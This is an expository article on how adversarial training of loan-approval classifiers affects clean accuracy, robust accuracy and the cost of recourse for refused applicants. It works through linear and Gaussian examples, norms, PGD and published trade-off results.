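# What adversarial training costs in accuracy and in recourse: the evidence from linear models and wide neural networks

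## What are adversarial training and recourse, and how is each measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants a bank should accept and those it should refuse. Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to a case do not alter its category. Recourse is a change that a refused person could make to get the opposite decision. The two ideas have separate literatures, but both depend on the smallest change that flips a decision.

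*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) describes a 28-year-old software engineer whose mortgage application is turned down by her bank's classifier. She wants to know why, and what she can do to get the loan later. She would benefit if a small change were enough, but the bank has reason to distrust such a change. An applicant who closes an idle credit card the day before applying is probably no more likely to repay, and a model that approves her for it is easy to fool. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu, 2023) points out that a plan that wins approval without improving a borrower's prospects of repayment puts both lender and borrower at financial risk.

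### Scores, boundaries and distances

The classifier takes as input a list x of d numbers describing the applicant, one for each feature (income, debt, years in current job and so on). It computes a score f(x) and approves the loan if the score exceeds a threshold, which can be set to 0 for convenience. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary.

An adversarial example is an input that is almost the same as a real one but that the model gets wrong. For photographs, "almost the same" means that people cannot see the difference. A table of loan applicants offers no such test, and Hardy and colleagues note that it is often unclear which edits to a row are attacks and which are real improvements. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, called the adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name".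 A counterfactual in their sense tells, for example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 that they would have had the loan at £45,000. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, object to the comparison because a person who follows such advice has to make a real effort and so does not fool the model in the usual sense. That is a fair point about people, but mathematically the search for an adversarial example and the search for a counterfactual both look for a nearby point on the other side of the model's decision boundary.

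The norm, or measure of distance, determines which inputs count as nearby. Suppose income and debt are on a common scale, and a change δ = (0.3, −0.4) raises income by 0.3 and lowers debt by 0.4.

| Norm | Rule | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | add up the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | take the straight-line distance | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | take the largest single change | 0.4 |

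A limit of 0.45 therefore allows this change under the ℓ∞ norm but not under the other two. The gap between the norms widens as more features change. If 20 features each move by 0.1, the ℓ∞ size is still 0.1, but the ℓ2 size is √(20 × 0.01), about 0.45, and the ℓ1 size is 2. This matters because researchers often use one norm for the attack and another for the applicant's effort. *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024), for example, bases its theory on ℓ∞ attacks and reports the cost of recourse in ℓ2.

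These numbers mean little until pounds, years and counts are on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median. A change of a given size therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely across the population.

### Training against the worst change

Standard training chooses the model's weights w so as to minimise the average loss L, a penalty for scores that disagree with the true outcomes y:

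minimise over w:  (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Adversarial training puts a second problem inside the first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max objective, which for a training set of n cases reads:

minimise over w:  (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

For each training case, the inner part of the objective finds the change to the features, of size at most ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimize the loss under those changes. The number ε is called the training radius, and setting ε = 0 gives standard training. The true outcome yᵢ stays fixed while the features change, so someone who defaulted still counts as a defaulter after any change of size at most ε. This is hard to dispute for a picture of a cat with a few altered pixels, but it is a substantive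 assumption for a borrower who has paid off some of her debt, and the conflict with recourse starts from it.

No general formula is known for the inner maximum of a neural network, so researchers usually search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For ℓ∞ changes, the search starts at the applicant's own features or at a random point close by. It uses the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each feature, to find which way each feature must move to increase the loss, and moves all of them a small step α in those directions. It then projects, moving any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and repeats both steps. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, a feature that starts at its original value and keeps moving the same way is 0.04 away after one step, 0.08 after two, and 0.10 instead of 0.12 after three. The loss increases throughout, and the "descent"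 in the name refers to the negative of the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

PGD can miss the worst change. To see how often this might happen, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each image they tested, using images from two standard collections. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack relying on gradients alone will not find much worse changes, but acknowledged that isolated ones could exist. This is good evidence, but it comes from images rather than tables of applicant data.

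Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst change within a stated radius. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the input unaltered is one of the permitted changes. Robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper limit on the true value, because PGD may fail to find a change that causes an error. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which Hardy and colleagues define as the share of test inputs whose classification the attack flips. This is not simply 100% minus robust accuracy. Suppose the model classifies 80 of 100 applicants correctly, and the attack flips 20 of those 80 and no others. Clean accuracy is then 80%, robust accuracy is 60%, and the attack success rate is 20%.

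### What makes recourse good or bad

Finding recourse for a refused applicant with features x means finding new features x′ that minimise a cost c(x, x′), subject to the conditions that f(x′) exceeds the threshold and that she can make the change. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) distinguishes features that a person can act on from immutable ones, such as age, and from those that can change in only one direction, such as holding a doctorate. In its hypothetical example, an applicant could win approval by going from five credit cards to three, or by cutting current debt from $3,250 to $1,000. Even a simple linear model may leave some people without recourse.

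Karimi and colleagues distinguish between identifying a profile that would have got the loan and identifying what the applicant should do to acquire that profile. The second requires knowledge of how features cause one another, since a new job changes both income and job tenure. Most methods, including the ones in the experiments on adversarial training, identify only the profile.

Recourse cost is the distance between a person's present features and the recommended ones. Krishna and colleagues and Hardy and colleagues both average the ℓ2 distance over test cases, which is a convenient but crude stand-in for effort. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci prefer to count how many percentiles of the population a person must move through. In their hypothetical example, a 22-year-old without a college degree is denied credit. One method's recommendation is to reduce her credit card debt from 5,000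 to 3,500 and raise her savings from 200 to 600, a total shift of 40 percentile points. Another's is to raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and go from five outside loans to two, a shift of 75 points.

Validity is the share of recommended changes that the model accepts. It can fall below 100% because a search can stop short of the decision boundary or run out of attempts. The denominator also varies between papers. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) divides the successes by the number of recommendations generated, whereas Krishna and colleagues divide by the size of the test set. If a method produces advice for 60 out of 100 people and the model accepts 54 of the new profiles, validity is 90% by the first definition and 54% by the second. A low figure by the second definition could mean that the method gave bad advice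 or that it often gave none.

Plausibility is how closely the recommended features resemble those of real people in the favoured class. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) gives the implausible example of a customer whose loan would be approved if she had a negative income. It proposes dividing the distance from the recommended profile to the nearest real, correctly classified person in the favoured class by the distance from that person to the next nearest one. A value around 1 means that the profile is about as close to real members of the class as they are to each other. Hardy and colleagues use a simpler measure, the average distance to the five nearest members of the favoured class. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), a software library for comparing recourse methods, measures how many of the five nearest neighbours the model would approve, so the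 result depends on the model's predictions as well as on the data. There is still no agreed definition, and *PAR* (2026) finds that methods differ substantially in how they define and enforce plausibility. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) identifies a limit that all of these measures share, which is that closeness to observed data shows that somebody could have this profile but not that this applicant could reach it.

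### Three ways to search for recourse

The experiments on adversarial training and recourse mainly use three search methods, which behave differently enough that a result for one may not hold for another.

The gradient method of Wachter and colleagues goes by the name SCFE, for score counterfactual explanations, in later work. It aims for a target score s, which may lie well beyond the decision boundary, and penalises distance d. In the version that Krishna and colleagues use, the objective is:

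minimise over x′:  (f(x′) − s)² + λ d(x, x′)

Wachter and colleagues originally multiplied the squared error by λ instead, and raised λ until the score was close enough to the target. In the later version, λ multiplies the distance penalty, so a larger λ keeps the recommendation closer to the applicant. Suppose there is one feature and the score equals it, f(x) = x, with the applicant at −1, the threshold at 0, the target at 1, and squared distance as the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives (x′ − 1) + λ(x′ + 1) = 0, so x′ = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the method recommends x′ ≈ 0.82. The applicant is approved, but she has moved 1.82 when anything just over 1 would have been enough. With λ = 2, it recommends x′ ≈ −0.33, which is below the threshold, so she is rejected again. Cost and validity under SCFE therefore depend on two settings, s and λ, as well as on the model. *counterfactuals*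 (2023), a paper on a software package for such methods, describes the general tension that a point close to the applicant tends to get a similar score, which may be far from the desired one.

Growing spheres, the method in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017), needs only the model's predictions, not its gradients or any data. It scatters random points in a small ℓ2 ball around the applicant. If any of them flips the decision, it halves the radius until none does. It then samples in successive shells further out until some point gets the other decision, and keeps the closest. To limit how many features the applicant must change, a second stage undoes the feature changes one by one, smallest first, for as long as the decision stays flipped. Laugel and colleagues wanted to learn about the classifier and acknowledged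 that the generated points might be unrealistic.

C-CHVAE, the method of Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, is designed to avoid such points. It uses an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a person's features into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the features from the code. The space of codes is called the latent space. C-CHVAE encodes the applicant's features, samples codes in widening spheres around her code, decodes each into a full profile and runs the classifier on it, stopping when the classifier approves one. Since the decoder was trained on data from real people, its profiles should look like real people. The method also holds immutable features fixed. In a test on artificial data with three clusters, growing spheres placed some points in an empty corner of the plane, while most of C-CHVAE's suggestions landed where data were dense. On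 two credit datasets, the more realistic suggestions also required larger percentile shifts. C-CHVAE minimises distance between codes, so the change in the features themselves may not be the smallest possible.

### The suspected trade-offs, and why simple models help

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes in its inputs, may make the model less accurate on people who have changed nothing. It may also mean that recourse requires larger changes and that a larger share of the recommended changes fail. If the model gives the same refusal everywhere within distance ε of an applicant, no change smaller than ε, measured in the same norm, will reverse the refusal. But adversarial training only pushes the model towards giving the same answer throughout that distance, and it does so around training cases, using their true outcomes. It is unclear from this whether the model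 gets there for a particular refused applicant, and what would be lost if it did.

Experiments can compare a standard model with a robust one, but the result may depend on the dataset, the radius, the norm and the search method, and it is hard to separate their effects. Linear models and very wide neural networks are useful here because their behaviour can be calculated. For a linear model, the inner maximum has an exact formula, so PGD is not needed. A very wide network behaves approximately like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new case with the training cases through a similarity function (for these networks, the neural tangent kernel), and this gives a formula for its scores as well. Neither is quite the model a bank would deploy, but in both we can trace how a change in ε moves the boundary.

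## What does adversarial training do to a linear classifier?

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant b called the intercept. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. A little algebra gives the exact formula for the worst change.

### The worst change to a linear score

Let the true outcome y be +1 for people who repaid and −1 for people who defaulted. The product y(w·x + b), called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side. A change δ in the features adds y(w·δ) to the margin. Under an ℓ∞ limit each feature can move by up to ε whatever the others do, so the attacker does most damage by moving every feature the full ε in the harmful direction. Feature j then takes ε|wⱼ| off the margin, and all the features together take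 off

ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|w_d| = ε‖w‖₁

The drop does not depend on x, so everyone in the data loses the same amount of margin. The fast gradient sign method needs only one step to find the change that causes this drop. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that the more elaborate searches developed for neural networks therefore bring no improvement here.

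For other norms, the drop is ε times the dual norm of the weights, written ‖w‖\*. This is the largest value of w·z when z has size 1 in the attacker's norm. Suppose the weights are 2 on income and −1 on debt, and ε = 0.1.

| Attacker's norm | Worst change for someone who repaid | Dual norm of the weights | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | income down 0.1, debt up 0.1 | ℓ1: 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.30 |
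| ℓ2 | both move, in proportion to their weights | ℓ2: √5 ≈ 2.24 | 0.22 |
| ℓ1 | income down 0.1, debt unchanged | ℓ∞: 2 | 0.20 |

Most classifiers use a loss ℓ that falls as the margin rises, so the change that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. The min-max problem then becomes an ordinary minimisation:

minimise over w and b:  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖\* )

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this formula that covers both classification and regression. With the usual convex losses, the training problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

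The same algebra shows whose decisions an attacker can flip. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, state that for a model without an intercept, some change of size ε can flip the decision exactly when ε‖w‖\* is at least the absolute score, |f(x)|. A person's distance from the decision boundary is therefore |f(x)| / ‖w‖\*.

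Vilucchio and colleagues also single out the attacks that don't change a person's true prospects. If those prospects are given by a linear score with weights w⋆, these attacks are the changes δ with w⋆·δ = 0, and none of them changes the decision of a classifier whose weights are proportional to w⋆. Adversarial training defends against every change within the radius, whether or not it affects the person's true prospects.

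### A penalty inside the loss

The term ε‖w‖\* resembles the penalties statisticians have long used to keep weights small. Lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss, which drives many weights to exactly zero, and ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂², which shrinks the weights but rarely removes any. The adversarial term is inside the loss rather than added to it, so its effect on the weights depends on how well the model fits each example, whereas the lasso and ridge penalties are the same for given weights however well the model fits.

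Differentiating the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)) for a margin m, shows that the pressure a case puts on ‖w‖\* is ε times the probability the model assigns to the wrong outcome after the attack. If the attack lowers every margin by 0.3, a case with margin 0.5 ends at 0.2, where that probability is 1/(1 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.45. A case with margin 5 ends at 4.7, where the probability is about 0.009, so it puts about one-fiftieth as much pressure on ‖w‖\* as the first case.

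If some weights classify every training case correctly even under attack, adversarial training alone puts no limit on the size of the weights. Doubling w and b doubles every attacked margin and so lowers every loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. A lasso or ridge penalty, by contrast, always limits the size of the weights. This may be why *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) studies an objective with a ridge penalty outside the loss as well as ε‖w‖₁ inside it.

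The difference vanishes for one loss, the negative of the margin. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that adversarial training then adds ε‖w‖₁ to the loss, which is an ordinary lasso penalty. Results for this linear loss are easy to derive, but they do not automatically carry over to logistic regression.

### What is known from linear regression

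The link with lasso and ridge is best understood in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a category. In the 2023 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues show that the worst squared error for one case is (|r| + ε‖w‖\*)², where r is the residual, the gap between outcome and prediction. Multiplying out the square and averaging over the cases gives three terms:

average of r²  +  2ε‖w‖\* × (average of |r|)  +  ε²‖w‖\*²

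The first term is the ordinary squared error and the third is an ordinary penalty on the weights. The middle term depends on both the error and the weights, so the penalty on the weights grows when the model fits badly.

In practice, adversarial training can give nearly the same weights as lasso or ridge. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, the weights under ℓ∞ training followed nearly the same path as the lasso weights as the penalty varied, and ℓ2 training resembled ridge. The match is exact only if the outcomes are positive, each feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its outcome in absolute size. Under these conditions, every ℓ∞ solution is also a lasso solution for some λ, though no formula converts ε into λ. If the features instead come from a distribution symmetric around zero, the match is approximate and improves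 with more data.

The two ends of the range of ε differ more from the older methods. At the top end, every weight is zero if and only if

ε ≥ ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σᵢ|yᵢ|

where the norm on the right is the attacker's. For an ℓ∞ attack, this means summing each feature's products with the outcome, taking the largest sum in absolute value and dividing it by the total absolute outcome. Beyond that radius the model ignores its inputs. Ridge regression in general never gets there, however large λ is.

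When there are more features than cases and many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, adversarial training picks the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm for all radii up to some threshold. Lasso and ridge only approach such a fit as λ goes to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues use a single case, with y = 1 and an x of ℓ2 length 1, to explain why the transition away from a perfect fit is sudden. If w = a·x, the quantity to minimise is |1 − a| + ε|a|. Its slope between a = 0 and a = 1 is ε − 1, so the best a is 1, a perfect fit, for any ε below 1 and 0, no fit at all, for any ε above 1.

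The all-zero threshold also applies to a logistic classifier without an intercept. Near w = 0, the logistic loss is almost linear in the margin, so non-zero weights reduce the loss only if they raise the average margin by more than the attack lowers it. If v is the average of yᵢxᵢ, this condition is w·v > ε‖w‖\*, which some w satisfies exactly when ‖v‖ > ε. The threshold is therefore ‖v‖, the same number the formula above gives when outcomes are coded as ±1.

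The middle term grows with the residuals, so noisier outcomes automatically strengthen the penalty. For lasso, a good λ depends on how noisy the outcomes are, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that ℓ∞ training can match lasso's error guarantee with a radius that does not depend on the noise level. The 2024 paper tests such a default radius by predicting a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes. The R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) was 0.35, compared with 0.38 for a lasso tuned by cross-validation, and the error ranges were wide and overlapping.

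These favourable results use a radius that shrinks as the data grow. A defender facing a real attacker cannot choose the radius that way, because the attacker's reach does not depend on how much data the defender collects. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both kinds of radius. It extends the formula to kernel methods by letting the attacker move the features that the kernel computes from the inputs. The worst squared error again has a norm inside the square, but it is now the norm of the whole prediction function. On Abalone, a standard regression dataset, the default radius gave an R² of 0.57 on unaltered data, the same as a tuned kernel ridge regression. Fixing the radius at 0.01 lowered this only to 0.56, but fixing it at 0.1 gave 0.38. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 on the inputs, the larger fixed radius did better,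 with an R² of 0.30 compared with 0.18 for the smaller.

### Direction, length and intercept

Splitting a linear classifier into three parts helps show how adversarial training worsens accuracy and recourse. The direction of the weights, meaning the ratios between them, determines the tilt of the boundary, and so how much debt offsets a given income. The length of the weights determines how fast the score rises as a person moves away from the boundary. The intercept divided by that length determines where the boundary lies.

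Clean accuracy depends on the direction and position of the boundary, but not on the length of w itself. Doubling both w and b makes the predicted probabilities more extreme but changes no decisions. If only w shrinks and b is not zero, the boundary moves. Adversarial training can therefore shrink the weights considerably without changing any decision, or it can change many decisions by altering the boundary's direction or position.

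### A worked example with 26 features

Suppose that people who repay and people who default are equally common, and that within each group the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The feature means are μ for people who repay and −μ for people who default. Among people who repay, one strong feature has a mean of 1 and 25 weak features have a mean of 0.3 each. The training data are unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

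Without an attack, the log-odds of repayment given the features are exactly 2μ·x, so standard logistic regression finds the weights w = 2μ, which are 2 for the strong feature and 0.6 for each weak one. The intercept is zero because the groups are equally common.

Under ℓ∞ training the weights become 2 times μ soft-thresholded at ε. Soft-thresholding moves each number towards zero by ε and sets it to zero if it would cross:

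η(μⱼ) = μⱼ − ε if μⱼ > ε;  0 if −ε ≤ μⱼ ≤ ε;  μⱼ + ε if μⱼ < −ε

The proof takes two steps.

1. Imagine an attacker who moves everyone in each group towards the other group, by ε in each feature or by just enough to bring that feature's mean to zero, whichever is less. The groups now have means η(μ) and −η(μ). Since this is only one of the permitted attacks, the worst-case loss of any classifier is at least its ordinary loss on the moved groups. The lowest possible ordinary loss there belongs to the weights 2η(μ), by the same log-odds calculation as before.
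2. For a classifier that has these weights, the worst attack moves every feature with a non-zero weight by the full ε, as the imagined attacker did. The other features have zero weight, so moving them makes no difference. The worst-case loss of 2η(μ) therefore equals the lower bound from step 1, and no other weights do better.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) also replaces the attack with a shift in the means, in a Gaussian model where one feature's mean drops from 1 to 1 − ε. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that the soft-thresholded means also give the highest robust accuracy of any linear classifier on such data. It finds the same rule in finite samples for the linear loss, with the sample average of yx in place of μ, if the weights have length at most 1.

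The accuracies follow from the distribution of the margin. For a randomly drawn person, y(w·x) is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, and an attack of size ε lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. The share of people whose margin stays positive is

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting ε = 0 gives clean accuracy. Multiplying w by a constant changes nothing, so the factor 2 can be dropped.

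For standard training, we take w = μ, which gives w·μ = 1 + 25 × 0.09 = 3.25, ‖w‖₂ = √3.25 ≈ 1.803 and ‖w‖₁ = 1 + 25 × 0.3 = 8.5.

- Clean accuracy is Φ(3.25 / 1.803) = Φ(1.803) ≈ 96.4%.
- Robust accuracy at radius 0.3 is Φ((3.25 − 0.3 × 8.5) / 1.803) = Φ(0.388) ≈ 65.1%.

For adversarial training at ε = 0.3, soft-thresholding leaves 0.7 for the strong feature and 0 for every weak one.

- Clean accuracy is Φ(0.7 × 1 / 0.7) = Φ(1) ≈ 84.1%.
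- Robust accuracy at radius 0.3 is Φ((0.7 − 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.7) = Φ(0.7) ≈ 75.8%.

The same steps for the radii in between give the following table.

| Training radius | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 96.4% | 65.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 96.3% | 68.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 95.0% | 72.4% |
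| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0 | 84.1% | 75.8% |

Training at a radius of 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 7.3 points. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by almost 11 more points and raises robust accuracy by only 3.4. Each weak feature is a poor predictor, but together they predict better than the strong one, since 25 of them alone would give an accuracy of Φ(√(25 × 0.09)) = Φ(1.5) ≈ 93.3%. But an ℓ∞ attacker can shift all of them at once, and at a radius of 0.3 this removes the difference between the groups in every weak feature.

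Above ε = 0.3 only one weight is nonzero, so the classifier's direction can no longer change. That weight is 2(1 − ε), which shrinks to zero at ε = 1, the radius at which all the weights in this example become zero. Clean accuracy stays at 84.1% until then, so over most of the range of radii, increasing ε changes only the length of the weight vector. The change of direction below 0.3 also alters how far a refused applicant must move to be approved, by an amount that depends on the norm.

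### The same data under an ℓ2 attack

An ℓ2 attacker has one budget for all the features together. The proof above works again if the imagined attacker moves each group straight towards the other by a distance ε. This shortens μ without turning it, and the trained weights are

w = 2μ(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)

for any ε below ‖μ‖₂ ≈ 1.803. With ε = 0.3 the factor in brackets is 0.834, so the strong feature's weight falls from 2 to 1.67 and each weak feature's from 0.6 to 0.50. The ratios between the weights are the same as before and the intercept is still zero. Every decision is therefore unchanged, and clean accuracy stays at 96.4%.

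An attack of size 0.3 is much smaller in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞, where moving all 26 features by 0.3 covers an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 × √26 ≈ 1.53. But training against an ℓ2 attack of size 1.53 still leaves the classifier's direction unchanged and clean accuracy at 96.4%, although robust accuracy at that radius is only Φ(1.803 − 1.53) ≈ 61%. In this example, whether clean accuracy suffers depends on the choice of norm, not just the size of the attack.

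This result depends on the features being uncorrelated and having equal variances. Otherwise, an ℓ2 attack would generally change the direction of the weight vector too. Limited data also change the result. For Gaussian groups and finite samples, *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) finds that ℓ2 training leaves clean accuracy unchanged when some linear classifier can separate the training data even under attack, and improves it when none can. ℓ∞ training lowers clean accuracy in the first case. In the second, it raises clean accuracy at small attack radii and lowers it once the radius passes a threshold.

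### When one group is larger

The intercept was zero when the two groups were the same size. If a share π of people repay, the log-odds gain the constant ln(π/(1 − π)), which is the intercept b in standard logistic regression. The two-step proof still holds with this constant, so adversarial training shrinks the weights but does not change b. The boundary therefore moves towards the smaller group, even under an ℓ2 attack. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the classifier with the highest ℓ2 robust accuracy among all classifiers, linear or not, has this same shifted boundary.

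They illustrate the shift with ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. Let t be a person's position along the line that joins the two group means, at 1 and −1. Standard training gives the score 2t − 1.39 and puts the boundary at t = 0.69. Adversarial training halves the weight on t, so the score is t − 1.39 and the boundary moves to t = 1.39, beyond the average member of the smaller group. Clean accuracy, calculated from the normal probabilities on each side of the boundary, drops from 88.8% to 86.3%, while robust accuracy, calculated the same way, rises from 79.2% to 81.4%. Refusing everyone would score 80% on both.

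Clean accuracy changes little overall, but accuracy on the minority class falls much more. When people who would repay are the minority, the model approves 35% of them, down from 62%. When most people would repay, the boundary moves the other way. The model approves more applicants and catches 35% of defaulters, down from 62%.

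## Why is clean accuracy lost, and would more data restore it?

The worked examples so far assumed unlimited training data, so more data could not restore the clean accuracy that adversarial training removed. Real lenders have a finite number of past loans to learn from. With finite data, adversarial training can also lower accuracy in ways that more data would fix, and it sometimes raises accuracy. The effect depends largely on whether the attack changes a person's true odds of repaying and on the number of training cases per feature.

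### Errors and near misses

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of people the classifier gets wrong when there is no attack. Boundary error is the share of people it gets right who are within ε of the decision boundary, so an attack can flip their decision. Nobody belongs to both groups, so the equation holds for any classifier on any data. In the 26-feature example, at radius 0.3, standard training gives 3.6% + 31.3% = 34.9%, and adversarial training at that radius gives 15.9% + 8.3% = 24.2%.

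The two parts of the equation need not conflict, because a classifier could be accurate and also keep its boundary well away from people. Zhang and colleagues construct a case where no classifier can do both. People's values on a single feature run evenly from 0 to 1, and the true outcome alternates between default and repayment in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but everyone is within ε of a stripe with the opposite outcome, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that approves everyone has a natural error of 50% and no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%. More data would not help in this case, because the conflict remains even for someone who knows exactly where the stripes are.

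Their training method, TRADES, minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty for how much an attack changes the score. In the striped example, a light penalty leads to the first of these classifiers, and a heavy penalty leads to one that approves everyone.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Stripes as narrow as the attack are artificial, but Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a similar conflict exists in data that resembles an ordinary table. Each person has one reliable feature, which equals the true outcome y (+1 or −1) with probability p and −y otherwise. Each person also has d weak features, all normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

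The average of the weak features has mean ηy and variance 1/d, so its sign is right with probability Φ(η√d). With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, this probability is Φ(3) ≈ 99.9%, although a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack of size 2η, here 0.06, moves the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that under this attack any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p).

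The reasoning is easy to follow with p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%.

1. The reliable feature misleads for 5% of people. The classifier gets only 1% of people wrong in total, so it gets at most a fifth of this 5% wrong. For the rest of them it follows the weak features and overrides the reliable one.
2. Now attack the other 95%. A person who will repay keeps a reliable feature of +1, but their weak features come to look like a defaulter's. Their profile is now typical of defaulters whose reliable feature misleads, and the classifier labels at least four fifths of such profiles as defaulters. The same happens in reverse to people who will default.
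3. At most a fifth of the 95% therefore keep the right decision, which is 19% of everyone.

If some of the classifier's errors fall among the 95% instead, the limit is lower. At a clean accuracy of 96% the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the reliable feature. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training produces that classifier when the model is a linear support vector machine (a classifier whose loss is zero once the margin is large enough), η is slightly larger, and p is no higher than 0.975. Under these conditions, standard training gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives an accuracy of p on both measures. With p = 0.95, adversarial training therefore raises robust accuracy by over 94 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 5.

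The result holds only if the reliable feature is sometimes wrong. If p = 1, a classifier can rely on that feature alone without losing accuracy. The result also depends on the norm, since moving 10,000 features by 0.06 each takes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06 but an ℓ2 radius of 6. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that a standard linear classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the robust one gave no weight to features below a certain threshold, much as soft-thresholding predicts.

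### Unequal groups and unequal variances

ℓ2 training cost nothing in the 26-feature example, but if the groups differ in size or the features in variance, there can be a loss even with unlimited data.

The effect of group size appeared in the example where 20% of people repay. Dobriban and colleagues prove that nothing can avoid it. For any classifier at all on such data, there is a linear one, with its boundary at right angles to the line joining the group means, that does at least as well on both clean and robust accuracy. The proof relies on a property of the normal distribution: among all regions that hold a given share of the population, a half-space gains the least when its border moves outwards by ε. The best possible trade-offs therefore come from sliding a single boundary along that line. In the earlier example, with ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.5, an intermediate position compares with the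 two ends as follows:

| Position of the boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (standard training) | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| 1.00 | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| 1.39 (adversarial training) | 86.3% | 81.4% |

Stopping at 1.00 gains 1.6 of the possible 2.2 points of robust accuracy and loses only 0.6 points of clean accuracy. No classifier can do better than this curve, however much data or computing power is used to train it. The attack shifts the boundary as a larger class imbalance would. Dividing the log-odds ln 4 by 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂ = 0.5 gives ln 16, so the robust boundary is where standard training would put it if defaulters outnumbered repayers by 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

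With three groups in a row, the change can be more drastic, and a small increase in ε can abruptly change which classifier has the highest robust accuracy. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, where a classifier that never predicts the middle group has higher robust accuracy than the most accurate classifier.

These results concern ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that the best linear classifier again has the highest robust accuracy of any classifier, even if the groups differ in size and the features are correlated. The loss in the 26-feature example is therefore not caused by using a linear model.

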